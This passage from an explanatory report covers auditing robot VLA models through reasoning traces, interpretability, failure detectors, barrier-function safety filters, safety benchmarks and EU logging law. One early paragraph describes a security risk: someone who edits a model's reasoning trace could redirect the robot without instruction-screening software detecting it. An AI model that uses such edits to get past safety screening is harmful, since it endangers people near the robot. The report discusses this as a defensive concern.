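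Training may strengthen the connection between a model's reasoning and its movements. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a driving model for reasoning that matched the scene, its own earlier steps and the planned path. This made the model about 1.6 times as responsive as a leading model to rare events edited into road images. But a stronger connection creates a security risk. Trinh and colleagues note that anyone able to edit the reasoning trace before the model acts on it could redirect the robot, and software that screens instructions would not detect the change.

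A developer who offers traces as explanations should therefore publish the results of substitution tests on the exact model the robot runs. Without those results, an auditor cannot tell whether a trace influenced the movement.

### Finding concepts inside the network

Interpretability researchers look for reasons in a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each input. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied the feed-forward layers, which make up a large part of a language model. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum:

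output = *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + *a*₃*w*₃ + …

Each *a* is one neuron's activation, which depends on the input, and each *w* is a fixed list of numbers that the neuron contributes. The researchers can calculate which words each *w* makes the model more likely to output. For one neuron in the vision-language model that π0 is built on, the top words included "mouse" and "keyboard". To steer a robot, they picked a group of neurons associated with a word such as "fast" or "up" and held only those neurons' activations at a chosen value.

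In simulation, OpenVLA's movements were on average 28% larger with the "fast" neurons activated than with the "slow" ones. The team then trained a version of π0 on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, without labelling which were which, and tested it on a real arm. Activating the "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy penguin along a lower path and had more effect than adding the word "low" to the instruction. The "slow" neurons reduced the size of the commands the network produced, but the arm did not carry out those commands in that test. The "high" and "fast" neurons had little effect, perhaps because the robot's normal movements were already high and fast.

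The method relies on word meanings, and a group of neurons can mix behaviours that an operator would want to keep apart. Häon and colleagues give the example of "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck". They also found that a neuron's meaning can change between tasks and models.

A single neuron may contribute to several concepts, so researchers have turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few items in a dictionary of "features":

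activations ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a feature's fixed direction and each *z* is its strength at that moment. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) applied this method to π0.5 and OpenVLA in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. The dictionary for one layer of π0.5 had 2,048 features, at most 100 of which could be active at once. The researchers looked at the moments in robot recordings when a feature was strongest and tried to work out what those moments had in common.

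One feature was strongly active when the gripper was above an object it was about to grasp, and another while the robot carried an object to its destination. To test these interpretations, the team added each feature's direction to the activations on three simulated tasks. With the first feature, the arm approached the object but hovered above it without picking it up. With the second, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, and on one task it pushed a basket out of the way. The features therefore influenced the robot's behaviour rather than just correlating with it.

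The team judged 95 of 120 randomly chosen features interpretable, but a feature counted even if it only recognised a scene from one training episode. An automatic classifier, based on 30 features that the researchers had labelled, rated about 98% of the features in one layer of π0.5 as memorised when the model had trained on a small simulated dataset. With a larger and more varied dataset, the figure was 95%. An auditor could use such figures to compare how much two versions of a model rely on memorised scenes, but not to predict what either version will do. Swann and colleagues also caution on their project page that a feature is not guaranteed to match a single human concept.

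A network can also contain information that it does not use, so finding an instruction in a VLA's activations does not show that the robot will obey it. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained simple classifiers to identify, from a VLA's activations, which type of instruction it had received. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate, yet when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 runs.

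Removing a concept is also difficult. Deleting a single feature made no difference in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations that Grant and colleagues tested, which suggests that networks often store a concept in several features. An engineer who deletes a feature for throwing therefore cannot assume the robot has lost the ability to throw.

Grant and colleagues copied activations recorded during one task into π0.5 while it was receiving images of a different scene. In simulation, the robot followed the path from the first task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. In a test with a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording. In all 50 trials with copied activations, the arm went to the old position, where it grasped at empty air or picked up whatever was there.

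The team concludes that these activations represent positions in the workspace, not the idea of a particular object. Without the copied activations, the arm went to the object's new position, so the result does not show that π0.5 normally ignores what it sees. The copying affected the last two layers of the action expert, where the network may already have settled on a movement. An investigator who wanted to know why the robot chose that movement would have to look earlier in the network. Grant and colleagues found some evidence of where to look. In four of the five VLAs they tested, changing activations in the part that processes language and images could make the robot choose the right task without any instruction.

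### Detecting failures from internal signals

A failure detector has the simpler job of recognising that a run is going wrong. According to the overview in *VLA-Scope* (2026), *SAFE* (2025) trains small networks on a VLA's internal activity from successful and failed runs. The detector then produces a failure score as the robot works.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a detector that needs no examples of failure. It measures how far the activations in the VLA's last layer are from those produced by its training demonstrations, and checks whether successive action chunks agree. For example, the commands that π0 leaves unused cover the same half second as the start of its next chunk. If the old commands move the gripper left and the new ones move it right, something may be wrong.

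A detector also needs a threshold for raising the alarm. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets it by conformal prediction, a statistical method that *SAFE* also uses. The developers set aside some successful runs and record how the score rises and falls during each one. They then choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, α, and draw a limit that varies over the course of the run. If α is 5%, about 95% of successful runs should stay below the limit from start to finish. The alarm sounds at the first moment when

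failure score at time *t* ≥ limit at time *t*

Lowering the limit gives earlier warnings and catches more failures, but it also interrupts more runs that would have succeeded. The false-alarm rate is guaranteed only for runs like those used to set the limit. *FailureSpot* trains and calibrates its detector on three tasks and tests it on seven others, where a 5% setting no longer guarantees a 5% false-alarm rate.

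Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose it catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successes. If it monitored a robot that succeeded 96% of the time, as Google's did on the Mercedes-Benz line, 1,000 attempts would include 40 failures and 960 successes. The detector would raise 32 correct alarms and 48 false ones. Operators who had to check every alarm might start to ignore them.

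Warning time matters as much as accuracy. An alarm that sounds as a glass hits the floor helps a later investigation but can't prevent the damage. A detector that reads π0's activations gets new ones only about every half second, so it may detect a sudden slip too late to stop the arm.

Some detectors also try to identify the type of failure, which would be more useful to an auditor. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes one that chooses between several types. The accuracy ranges below cover three ways of labelling the training data.

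| Setting | Tasks seen in training | Unseen tasks | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tests | 28–39% | 19–26% | 14% |
| Real robot | 54–57% | 13–22% | 20% |

On unseen tasks with the real robot, the detector did no better than guessing. Its diagnosis could suggest where to look first after a failure on a familiar task, but an investigator should disregard it on a new one. The more modest detector in *VLA-Scope* adds up separate contributions from the robot's commands and the network's internal activity, so an engineer can see which of them triggered an alarm, but not why the robot failed.

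### How the methods compare with reading a program

| Check | Written reasoning | Interpretability | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the policy before it runs | The stated next step, moments before the robot moves | Some of the concepts in the network, but not the rules for using them | Nothing |
| Testing it by machine against rules | Rules about what the trace may contain | Rules that refer to a feature, if the feature is reliable | Whether a run resembles a failure, but not whether it breaks a rule |
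| Bounding what it can do | Nothing | Nothing firm, because steering only changes tendencies | Nothing, unless other software stops the robot after an alarm |
| Reproducing a run | Nothing, and the recorder has to save the trace as well | Nothing | Nothing |
| Locating a fault | A mistaken belief about the scene, if the trace affected the movement | Possibly the concept involved | Roughly when the run went wrong |

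Written reasoning looks most like a program, but the network does not have to follow it. In the block program, line 8 stops the robot from attempting a fourth move because the computer executes that line. A thinking VLA might write that it has moved three blocks and is finished, but nothing forces the network to stop. A reviewer can also work out from the program what the robot would do in situations that have not happened yet, such as an empty table, while a reasoning trace covers only the scene in front of the robot.

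Interpretability could in principle provide that kind of general knowledge. Swann and colleagues found a feature that became strong as the robot neared the end of a task. A researcher could test whether strengthening it makes the robot stop, but the result would not prove that the robot always stops after three blocks.

These methods could help fill some of the gaps that readable code leaves. Interpretability might help explain why an object detector mistook a sponge for a banana, and a failure detector could monitor a VLA that the program calls.

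In the invented run where the glass broke during a 20-second VLA call, a failure detector might narrow the time of the accident to a second or two. If the VLA wrote traces, they might show whether it had mentioned the glass. An investigator could then edit the glass out of the trace and rerun the network to see whether the movement changed. Rerunning the network also reproduces its activations, so nobody needs to have saved them. Recovering the reasons for a movement therefore depends first on being able to reproduce it.

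## What can safety limits outside the model guarantee?

An engineer can stop a robot from making a dangerous movement without knowing why the VLA chose it. A safety controller is conventional software or hardware that limits or stops the robot whatever the VLA commands. It can set bounds that a VLA alone lacks, but these hold only under certain conditions, such as accurate sensing, and cover only hazards that someone has described in advance.

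### Limits on force, speed and space

The simplest limits apply to every command. Software can cap the speed of each joint, and the motor controller can cap the electric current, which limits how hard the joint pushes. A workspace limit rejects any target outside a chosen region, such as the space above a table. An engineer can read and test the code for these limits, and they still apply after the developer retrains the VLA.

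*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) proposes a design for robots that use general-purpose models. The lowest layer of software enforces safety limits without waiting for the model to finish reasoning. A separate monitor checks for urgent events, such as a person entering the workspace, and can slow or stop the robot directly. The monitor may use fixed rules, a small vision-language model or both.

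A protective stop has to begin early enough. Suppose an arm is moving towards a person at 1 m/s, the monitor takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the arm by 5 m/s every second:

stopping distance = 1 × 0.1 + 1² / (2 × 5) = 0.2 m

For the arm to stop 0.5 m from a person standing still, the monitor must trigger the stop at 0.7 m. If the person is walking towards the arm at 1 m/s, they cover another 0.3 m before the arm stops, so the trigger distance rises to 1 m.

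These limits do not cover some hazards. An arm moving slowly and with little force can still cut someone with a knife, and a workspace limit on the gripper does not contain an object the gripper throws. Stopping can also cause harm if a humanoid loses its balance or an arm is holding something hot against a person. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* therefore requires the software to confirm that the robot has stopped in a suitable position before sending it a conflicting command.

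### How a control barrier function works

A control barrier function lets a filter slow the robot gradually as it approaches a limit. The engineer defines a safety margin *h* that is zero at the limit and positive on the safe side. For a robot that must stay at least 0.5 m from a person, the margin is the distance between them minus 0.5 m. The filter permits only commands for which

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α × *h*

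The constant α sets how quickly the margin may shrink. Far from the limit, the robot may approach fairly fast. At the limit, *h* is zero and the margin may not shrink at all. If the condition holds at every moment, then after *t* seconds

*h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0) × e^(−α*t*)

The right-hand side never falls below zero, so a robot that starts on the safe side stays there.

To apply the condition, the filter needs a model of how the robot responds to commands. If *x* is the robot's state and *u* is the command, a common form of the model is

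rate of change of *x* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*) × *u*

Here *f* describes how the state changes without a command, and *g* describes the command's effect. The margin then changes at the rate

rate of change of *h* = ∇*h* · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*) × *u*) + ∂*h*/∂*t*

The gradient ∇*h* describes how the margin varies with the robot's state, so the first term gives the effect of the robot's movement. The last term gives the effect of moving obstacles. The margin *h* is a control barrier function only if the robot always has at least one command that satisfies the condition.

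Suppose the person is 0.8 m away and α is 1 per second. The margin is 0.3 m, so the robot may approach at no more than 0.3 m/s. At 0.6 m, the maximum is 0.1 m/s.

The filter changes the VLA's command as little as possible. It chooses the permitted velocity *v* that minimises

‖ *v* − *v*(VLA) ‖²

If the VLA commands 0.5 m/s towards the person and 0.2 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.3 m/s and doesn't change the sideways speed. It would pass a command to approach at 0.2 m/s unchanged.

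The same example shows how the guarantee can fail. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the robot must back away at 0.7 m/s to satisfy the condition, and it may be too slow or have no room. If the sensor reads 0.8 m when the true distance is 0.7 m, and this 0.1 m error persists, the filter will let the robot get as close as 0.4 m to the person.

### A filter on π0.5

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, applied this method to π0.5 without retraining it. Their software divides the space around the arm into small cells and uses depth sensors to mark which ones contain obstacles. It then calculates a smooth margin that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space, by solving Poisson's equation:

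∇²*h* = *f*, with *f* < 0

In this equation, *f* is a function that the engineers choose. The filter checks the margin at hundreds of points spread over the arm and enlarges the obstacles slightly to cover the gaps between points. When the gripper picks something up, the software adds points around that object too.

The experiments tested the filter on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark that puts obstacles near the objects or in the arm's path. They also retested *VLSA* (2025), an earlier filter that surrounds the most dangerous obstacle with an ellipsoid and protects only the gripper end of the arm. Each figure below covers 1,600 runs.

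| Result | π0.5 alone | With the VLSA filter | With the new filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided collisions | 23.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% |
| Completed the task | 49.1% | 68.1% | 55.5% |
| Completed it without a collision | 18.3% | 54.4% | 52.1% |

Both filters raised task success overall, partly because they prevented some collisions that would have ended the task. The new filter cut collisions to about a third of VLSA's rate, but the robot completed fewer tasks with it than with VLSA. On tasks that varied the target object, the new filter reduced π0.5's success rate from 49.5% to 39.0%. In some of these failures, π0.5 kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching. In others, the arm needed a long detour, but π0.5 plans only a short way ahead.

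The new filter still allowed collisions in 8.8% of runs, even though Wilkinson and colleagues proved that it prevents them under their assumptions. They identify three causes. The sensors never detected some obstacles. Some objects slipped in the gripper, so the added points no longer surrounded them. The third cause was specific to the simulator, which gives some objects invisible collision shapes larger than the objects themselves. Touching one of these shapes could push the arm off its commanded velocity, and the proof assumes that the arm follows that velocity closely.

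The team also ran the filter on a real arm, using two lidar scanners and two stereo cameras. They trained π0.5 to put a banana in a bowl on an uncluttered table, then added clutter. Without the filter, the arm completed the task but hit several objects. With it, the arm avoided them all. In another trial, a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way, and the arm completed the task twice without a collision.

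The filter ran 150 times a second and the obstacle map updated 40 times a second, so the arm could respond to a hand without waiting for π0.5's next action chunk. These trials show the method can work on a real robot, but they are too few to establish a failure rate.

### Which objects may the robot touch?

A filter that treated every object as an obstacle would stop the robot from picking anything up. Wilkinson and colleagues take the targets from the task description, find them with an object detector and remove them from the obstacle map. If the detector mistakes a glass for the target, the filter will no longer keep the robot from hitting the glass. The guarantee therefore depends partly on the detector, which is a neural network, even though the filter is conventional software.

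*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets the target from the VLA itself. It identifies an attention head, a component of π0.5, that usually gives most weight to the part of the image containing the object the arm is about to approach. The filter treats every object except that one as an obstacle, or all of them if none clearly stands out.

In simulated tests with moving obstacles, this filter reduced collisions from 76% of runs to 27%, averaged over four groups of tasks, while task success stayed at about 69%. A filter that located the obstacles only at the start reduced collisions to just 71%. When Park and colleagues' filter finds no safe command, it makes an emergency stop.

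This filter is less independent of the VLA than a safety controller should be. If π0.5 steers the arm toward the wrong object, the filter will probably exempt that object. The filter also protects only the gripper end of the arm, so the robot's elbow can still hit someone. Park and colleagues describe their margin as practical rather than as a formal guarantee, because it simplifies the geometry and omits the lower-level controller that moves the joints.

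### Hazards that distance cannot describe

A distance limit cannot express the rule that a robot should not hand a child a knife. A filter that keeps the gripper half a metre from people would block every handover. If an engineer relaxes the limit so that the robot can pass someone a cup, the robot can also pass a child a knife, just as slowly and gently. To block only the dangerous handover, a check has to identify the object and the person and apply a rule about the combination.

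*LEASH* (2026) introduces RoboRisk, a benchmark for hazards that depend on meaning. Across six general-purpose models controlling robots, the harm rate ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%. To reduce harm, the paper adds three safety gates outside the planning model. The planner and the gates share one safety policy, which keeps the rules consistent, but a hazard missing from that policy could pass through every gate.

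Google's ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark tests whether models recognise physical danger and obey limits specific to a robot's body, such as limits on force. Its project page, *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, describes generating realistic images and videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, every major model tested broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025.

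A developer can also train a filter to accept rules in words. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested one on several simulated tasks. The filter worked better when it received the obstacles' exact positions than when it inferred them from camera images. With images, collision rates remained high on the grabbing and wiping tasks. Rules in words cover more kinds of hazard than a distance limit, but a learned filter is another network that an engineer cannot read.

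### Google's tests of Gemini Robotics 2

In a hybrid, the orchestrator can check an instruction before the VLA receives it. Google introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark with Gemini Robotics 2 in July to test this. According to Parada, it measures whether the orchestrator refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. An orchestrator that passed would refuse to send the VLA "hand the knife to the child". But the refusal test doesn't cover mistakes the VLA makes while carrying out a safe instruction, such as picking up the knife when told "hand the spoon to the child".

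According to Utomo's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026), Google's launch post gives no ASIMOV-Agentic scores and leaves them to a separate safety report. Utomo does list Google's results on two other safety tests.

| Model | Followed safety instructions | Human proximity test, at 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
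| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

Google released ER 1.6 only in April, so its orchestrators improved a great deal in a few months. Hansen and Xu add that after ER 2 stopped a humanoid because a person was nearby, it resumed work only when the area was clear. But ER 2 was still wrong 7% of the time on the proximity test, a high rate for a system meant to protect people. The score also does not separate missed people from false alarms.

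Speed is another reason not to rely on the orchestrator alone. Utomo notes that the streaming version of ER 2 accepts at most one image a second, so a person walking at 1 m/s could cover the whole test distance between two images. A protective stop needs a faster sensor that can halt the robot without waiting for the model.

Google DeepMind does not present its robotics models as safety controllers. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that Gemini Robotics 1.5's ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026) tells users "not to use the Robotics Models for safety-critical applications or work". These include healthcare, transportation, and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone or damage property. A factory where people work beside robots could easily fit that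 description, so it would need protection that does not depend on the model.

Google DeepMind recommends several layers of protection for its on-device VLA: a reasoning model to check the meaning of the task, low-level controllers to handle collisions, balance and force, and safety functions in the robot's hardware. Google compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places.

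Safety layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If one layer misses 10% of hazards, another misses 5%, and their failures are unrelated, only 0.5% of hazards will get past both. But if both rely on the same camera, anything that blocks it can make them fail together. A reviewer should therefore ask which sensors and models the layers share, as well as how many layers there are.

Good results on these tests also do not show that a whole robot is safe. *ARC* points out that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but does not certify a system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Certification has its own rules, and what a robot may do depends on its hardware and surroundings as well as its model.

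### What the limits leave unexplained

A limit can prevent a movement, but it does not show why the policy commanded it.

| Limit | What it assumes | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Force or speed cap | The robot's sensors and motor controllers work | Why the VLA commanded so much force or speed |
| Workspace limit | The software has an accurate model of the arm and its position | Why the arm was heading outside the region |
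| Protective stop | A sensor detects the person in time, and stopping is safe | Whether the VLA had detected the person |
| Barrier-function filter | The obstacle map is accurate, the right objects are exempt, and the arm follows its commands | Why the VLA's path led towards an obstacle |
| Check on meaning | Someone has listed the hazard, and the model recognises it | Why the model judged an instruction safe or unsafe |

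A filter can still help an investigator find out why the protection failed. In the invented run where the glass broke during a 20-second VLA call, the log contained only movement commands. With Wilkinson's filter, it could also contain the VLA's original commands, the altered ones and the obstacle map. If the glass was missing from the map, the sensors had missed it or the software had wrongly exempted it. If it was on the map and the filter had commanded the arm to avoid it, the arm may not have followed its commands. The maps for the whole call would take up only about 64 megabytes uncompressed, at one bit per cell.

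The record of original commands is also useful when nothing goes wrong. Because a filter can correct dangerous commands, a robot with no accidents may still be running a VLA that often commands it to move towards people. An operator who counts the filter's interventions can discover this before a sensor fails and an uncorrected command reaches the motors.

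## What do law and safety standards require to be recorded?

A log of the commands that a safety filter altered would be useful after an accident, but robot makers have little legal duty to keep one. From January 2027, European law will require some records about a robot's safety functions, but not a human-readable policy or a full record of a VLA's inputs and commands.

That law can be read in two ways. On one reading, it protects readable control, because it refers to source code, logs and robots that explain their plans. On the other, it requires evidence about the safety functions but no examination of the VLA. To test both readings, suppose a VLA with fixed weights controls an arm that packs metal parts. A laser scanner detects people, and a certified conventional safety controller stops the arm when anyone comes within a metre.

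### When an outsider has to examine the robot

The main law is the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027. It covers machines that companies sell or put into use in the EU, but not those designed for temporary research use in laboratories.

Most makers assess their own machines and declare that the machines meet the safety requirements. For six categories, an independent organisation called a notified body must take part in the assessment. Two of these categories cover safety components and embedded systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving". A safety function reduces a risk to people, for example by stopping the arm when someone approaches.

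The packing arm is in neither category, because the VLA does the packing and conventional equipment protects people. Person detectors and safety logic units are on a second list, and their makers can assess them without a notified body if they follow official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The arm is on neither list, so its maker can assess it without a notified body. If the maker replaced the scanner with a self-evolving network that detected people in camera images, a notified body would have to take part in the assessment, but "in respect only of those systems", so it would not have to examine the VLA.

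The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), as adopted, lists the opacity of learned systems as one reason for outside assessment. But the regulation requires that assessment only for learned systems that perform safety functions.

The lawmakers also left "self-evolving" undefined, which matters because most networks stop learning before they are used. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the term depends on a system's capabilities and not only on when it learns. If so, most machine-learning components would probably have to meet the stricter requirements. The preamble offers some support for this reading, because it exempts software that cannot learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A network with fixed weights may meet the first condition, but nobody programmed its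 behaviour in the usual sense. The main objection is that if every trained network were self-evolving, the lawmakers could have written "machine learning". Intertek would also gain business from the broader reading.

The European Commission is writing a non-binding guide to the law. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an expert group approved the chapter on software tampering on 5 November 2026, but the guide's editors had not fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions.

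### Logs and source code

The Machinery Regulation sets three retention periods.

| Record | How long |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation | At least 10 years after the machine goes on the market or into use |
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload |
| Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | One year after collection |

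An "intervention" here appears to mean someone accessing or changing the software, not a safety controller stopping the arm. The one-year rule applies only to machines that have self-evolving behaviour or logic and operate with varying levels of autonomy. If the packing arm counts as such a machine, its maker must record data about decisions to stop, even though the stop function is conventional. The rule does not cover the VLA's decisions about how to pack.

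The two logs exist "exclusively" to show national authorities that the machine meets the requirements, and an authority must give reasons for requesting them. Injured workers and insurers have no right to see the logs under this rule. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive partly fills this gap. It lets a court order a maker to disclose relevant evidence, though this cannot include camera images that nobody saved, and the court can presume a defect if the maker fails to comply.

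An authority can also request source code if it needs it to check compliance. The European Union defines source code as the installed software, written so that it is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". A VLA's weights do not fit that definition, though the code that loads them does. An engineer could read all of that code without learning when the arm will open its gripper. The rule does not require makers to control robots with readable code. Because the definition covers only the installed version, it may also exclude a program that a coding agent writes during a task and then discards.

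The law is stricter about safety limits. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and the robot must not change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. In the trial described earlier, a robot hand's only protection was a temperature threshold that Astra chose, an arrangement that was acceptable at most as an experiment.

### Requirements that could reach the VLA

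Other requirements apply to the whole machine. The maker has to assess every risk the machine presents, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and the arm must not drop or eject anything it holds. A stop that works only when someone comes within a metre does not prevent a VLA-controlled arm from throwing a metal part at a person two metres away. The maker has to address that hazard another way, such as with a fence or evidence from tests. Neither requires the VLA to be readable, and a fence can meet the requirement without much testing of the VLA.

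If the arm counts as self-evolving, it also has to stay within its "defined task and movement space". Engineers can define the movement space with a workspace limit, but the task is harder to define for a robot marketed for its ability to follow new instructions.

The best evidence for the first reading is a requirement that a self-evolving machine tell operators, where relevant, "what it is going to do and why". This comes close to a duty to give reasons. But it belongs to the rules on ergonomics, which aim to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. It does not require anyone to save the explanation, and it does not specify how to check whether the explanation is true. A VLA that wrote a reasoning trace before each movement might appear to comply, although in experiments, changing such a trace sometimes had little effect on what the robot did.

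Retraining the VLA will often not require a new assessment. A software change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary. The manufacturer should consider planned updates in its original risk assessment. If a factory retrained the arm to handle knives and had to add a guard that altered the safety control system, it would take on the manufacturer's duties. A planned update might trigger no new obligations, even if it changed how the arm grasped every part.

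### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

The EU's AI Act places much fuller duties on providers of systems it classifies as high-risk. They have to build in automatic event logging, keep the logs for at least six months and prepare technical documentation. They also have to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it. These duties were due to apply to AI in machinery from August 2027.

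In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed when and how the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to machinery. Most of these rules will no longer apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation requirements that reflect them, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German workplace-safety body, notes that the change had long been contentious and came at short notice. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that machine makers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

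The Commission has to carry over the duties on logging, documentation, human oversight, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The list does not include Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires a business that uses a high-risk system to keep the logs it controls. That could matter for robots, because the factory may hold the logs instead of the maker.

Even the new requirements may not cover the packing arm's VLA. They will apply only to high-risk AI, and an AI component of a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the machine needs a third-party assessment. The Omnibus counts a component as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, whether or not its purpose is to protect them. The maker could argue that the scanner and controller would prevent any VLA failure from causing harm, and an authority could reply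 that they do not stop thrown parts. But even if the authority won, the arm would not meet the second condition, because its maker can assess it without a third party.

These rules give makers a reason to keep safety functions out of the VLA. A maker that relied on the VLA to avoid people might need assessment by a notified body and, from 2028, much fuller logs. It can avoid both by using a conventional controller instead. This makes the stop function easier to audit, because engineers can read and test it, but a maker that relies less on the VLA for safety also has to record less about the VLA.

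### Standards for arms, humanoids and learned components

Technical standards supply the details that the law leaves out. Makers can use other methods, but if they follow an officially recognised standard, authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other its installation. Together they set requirements for functions such as stops and limits on speed and position, including how reliable these functions must be, and cover contact between robots and people who share a workspace. The packing arm's maker would use the standard to design and test the stop, but the standard does not require anyone to explain why the VLA chose a particular movement.

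The rules on stopping a machine are harder to apply to humanoids. The Machinery Regulation normally requires a machine to cut the power to its motors once it has stopped, which would make a humanoid fall over. It allows the power to stay on where operation requires it, if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state. An emergency stop must also avoid creating new risks. A humanoid may therefore have to keep balancing while stopped. If a network such as Figure's System 0 does the balancing, the network could be performing a safety function, and a notified body might have to examine it. Humanoids could then get more outside scrutiny than arms on fixed bases. In 2025 an ISO group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively.

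Functional-safety standards, which cover the reliability of protective systems, do not fit learned components well. ISO 13849 sets reliability levels for machine controls. At level d, common for industrial robots, a safety function must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours from random hardware faults. For software, the standard relies on a controlled process in which engineers specify what the code must do, then review and test it against that specification, but they cannot write such a specification for each weight in a network.

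Testing alone is a poor substitute. To show with 95% confidence that a learned person detector has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, a developer would need about 3 million hours of testing without a dangerous failure. That would take 1,000 robots about four months of continuous running, with people approaching them as often as in normal use.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, offers guidance but sets no requirements. It classifies uses of AI by how far they can affect a safety function. A VLA fully separated from the stop function would be classed as having no effect on it, so this approach also directs attention away from the VLA.

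### What an adequate record would contain

The laws and standards mostly support the second reading. They protect readable control only indirectly, by making a conventional safety function easier to certify than a learned one. To reproduce and examine a VLA's movements, an investigator would need much more detailed records than the Machinery Regulation requires.

| Item | Does the Machinery Regulation require it? |
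|---|---|
| VLA version and weights | Partly: the robot has to identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of software changes, but nobody has to keep old weights |
| Instruction, with any orchestrator calls or generated code | No |
| Camera images and joint readings | No, except possibly those that a safety function used |
| Starting noise for each action chunk | No |
| Commands from the VLA | No |
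| Stops, and commands that safety software altered | Data on safety decisions for one year, if the robot counts as self-evolving |
| Manual takeovers by an operator | No |

The first row is even weaker for a VLA that runs in the cloud, because the rules on software changes refer to software installed on the machine. A provider could replace the model without changing anything on the robot.

Storage is not a serious obstacle. The three-camera robot described earlier would use 172,800 images in an eight-hour shift. At OpenVLA's resolution, these would take up about 26 gigabytes uncompressed. The images from 250 shifts would take up 6.5 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The commands would add about 80 megabytes a shift, and each saved version of a model the size of π0 would add about 7 gigabytes.

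Privacy is a better objection, because the images may show workers all day. A maker could keep only the last few minutes of images and save them permanently after a stop, a collision or an operator's request. But the evidence of any accident that nobody noticed in time would be lost.

Suppose the packing arm throws a metal part and injures a worker two metres away. The scanner correctly reports that nobody is within a metre, so the controller does not stop the arm. A maker that had kept every required log could show that the stop function worked as designed. The authority could still find the machine unsafe because it ejected a part. But unless the maker had chosen to save the images, commands and model version, nobody could rerun the network to investigate why it opened the gripper mid-swing.
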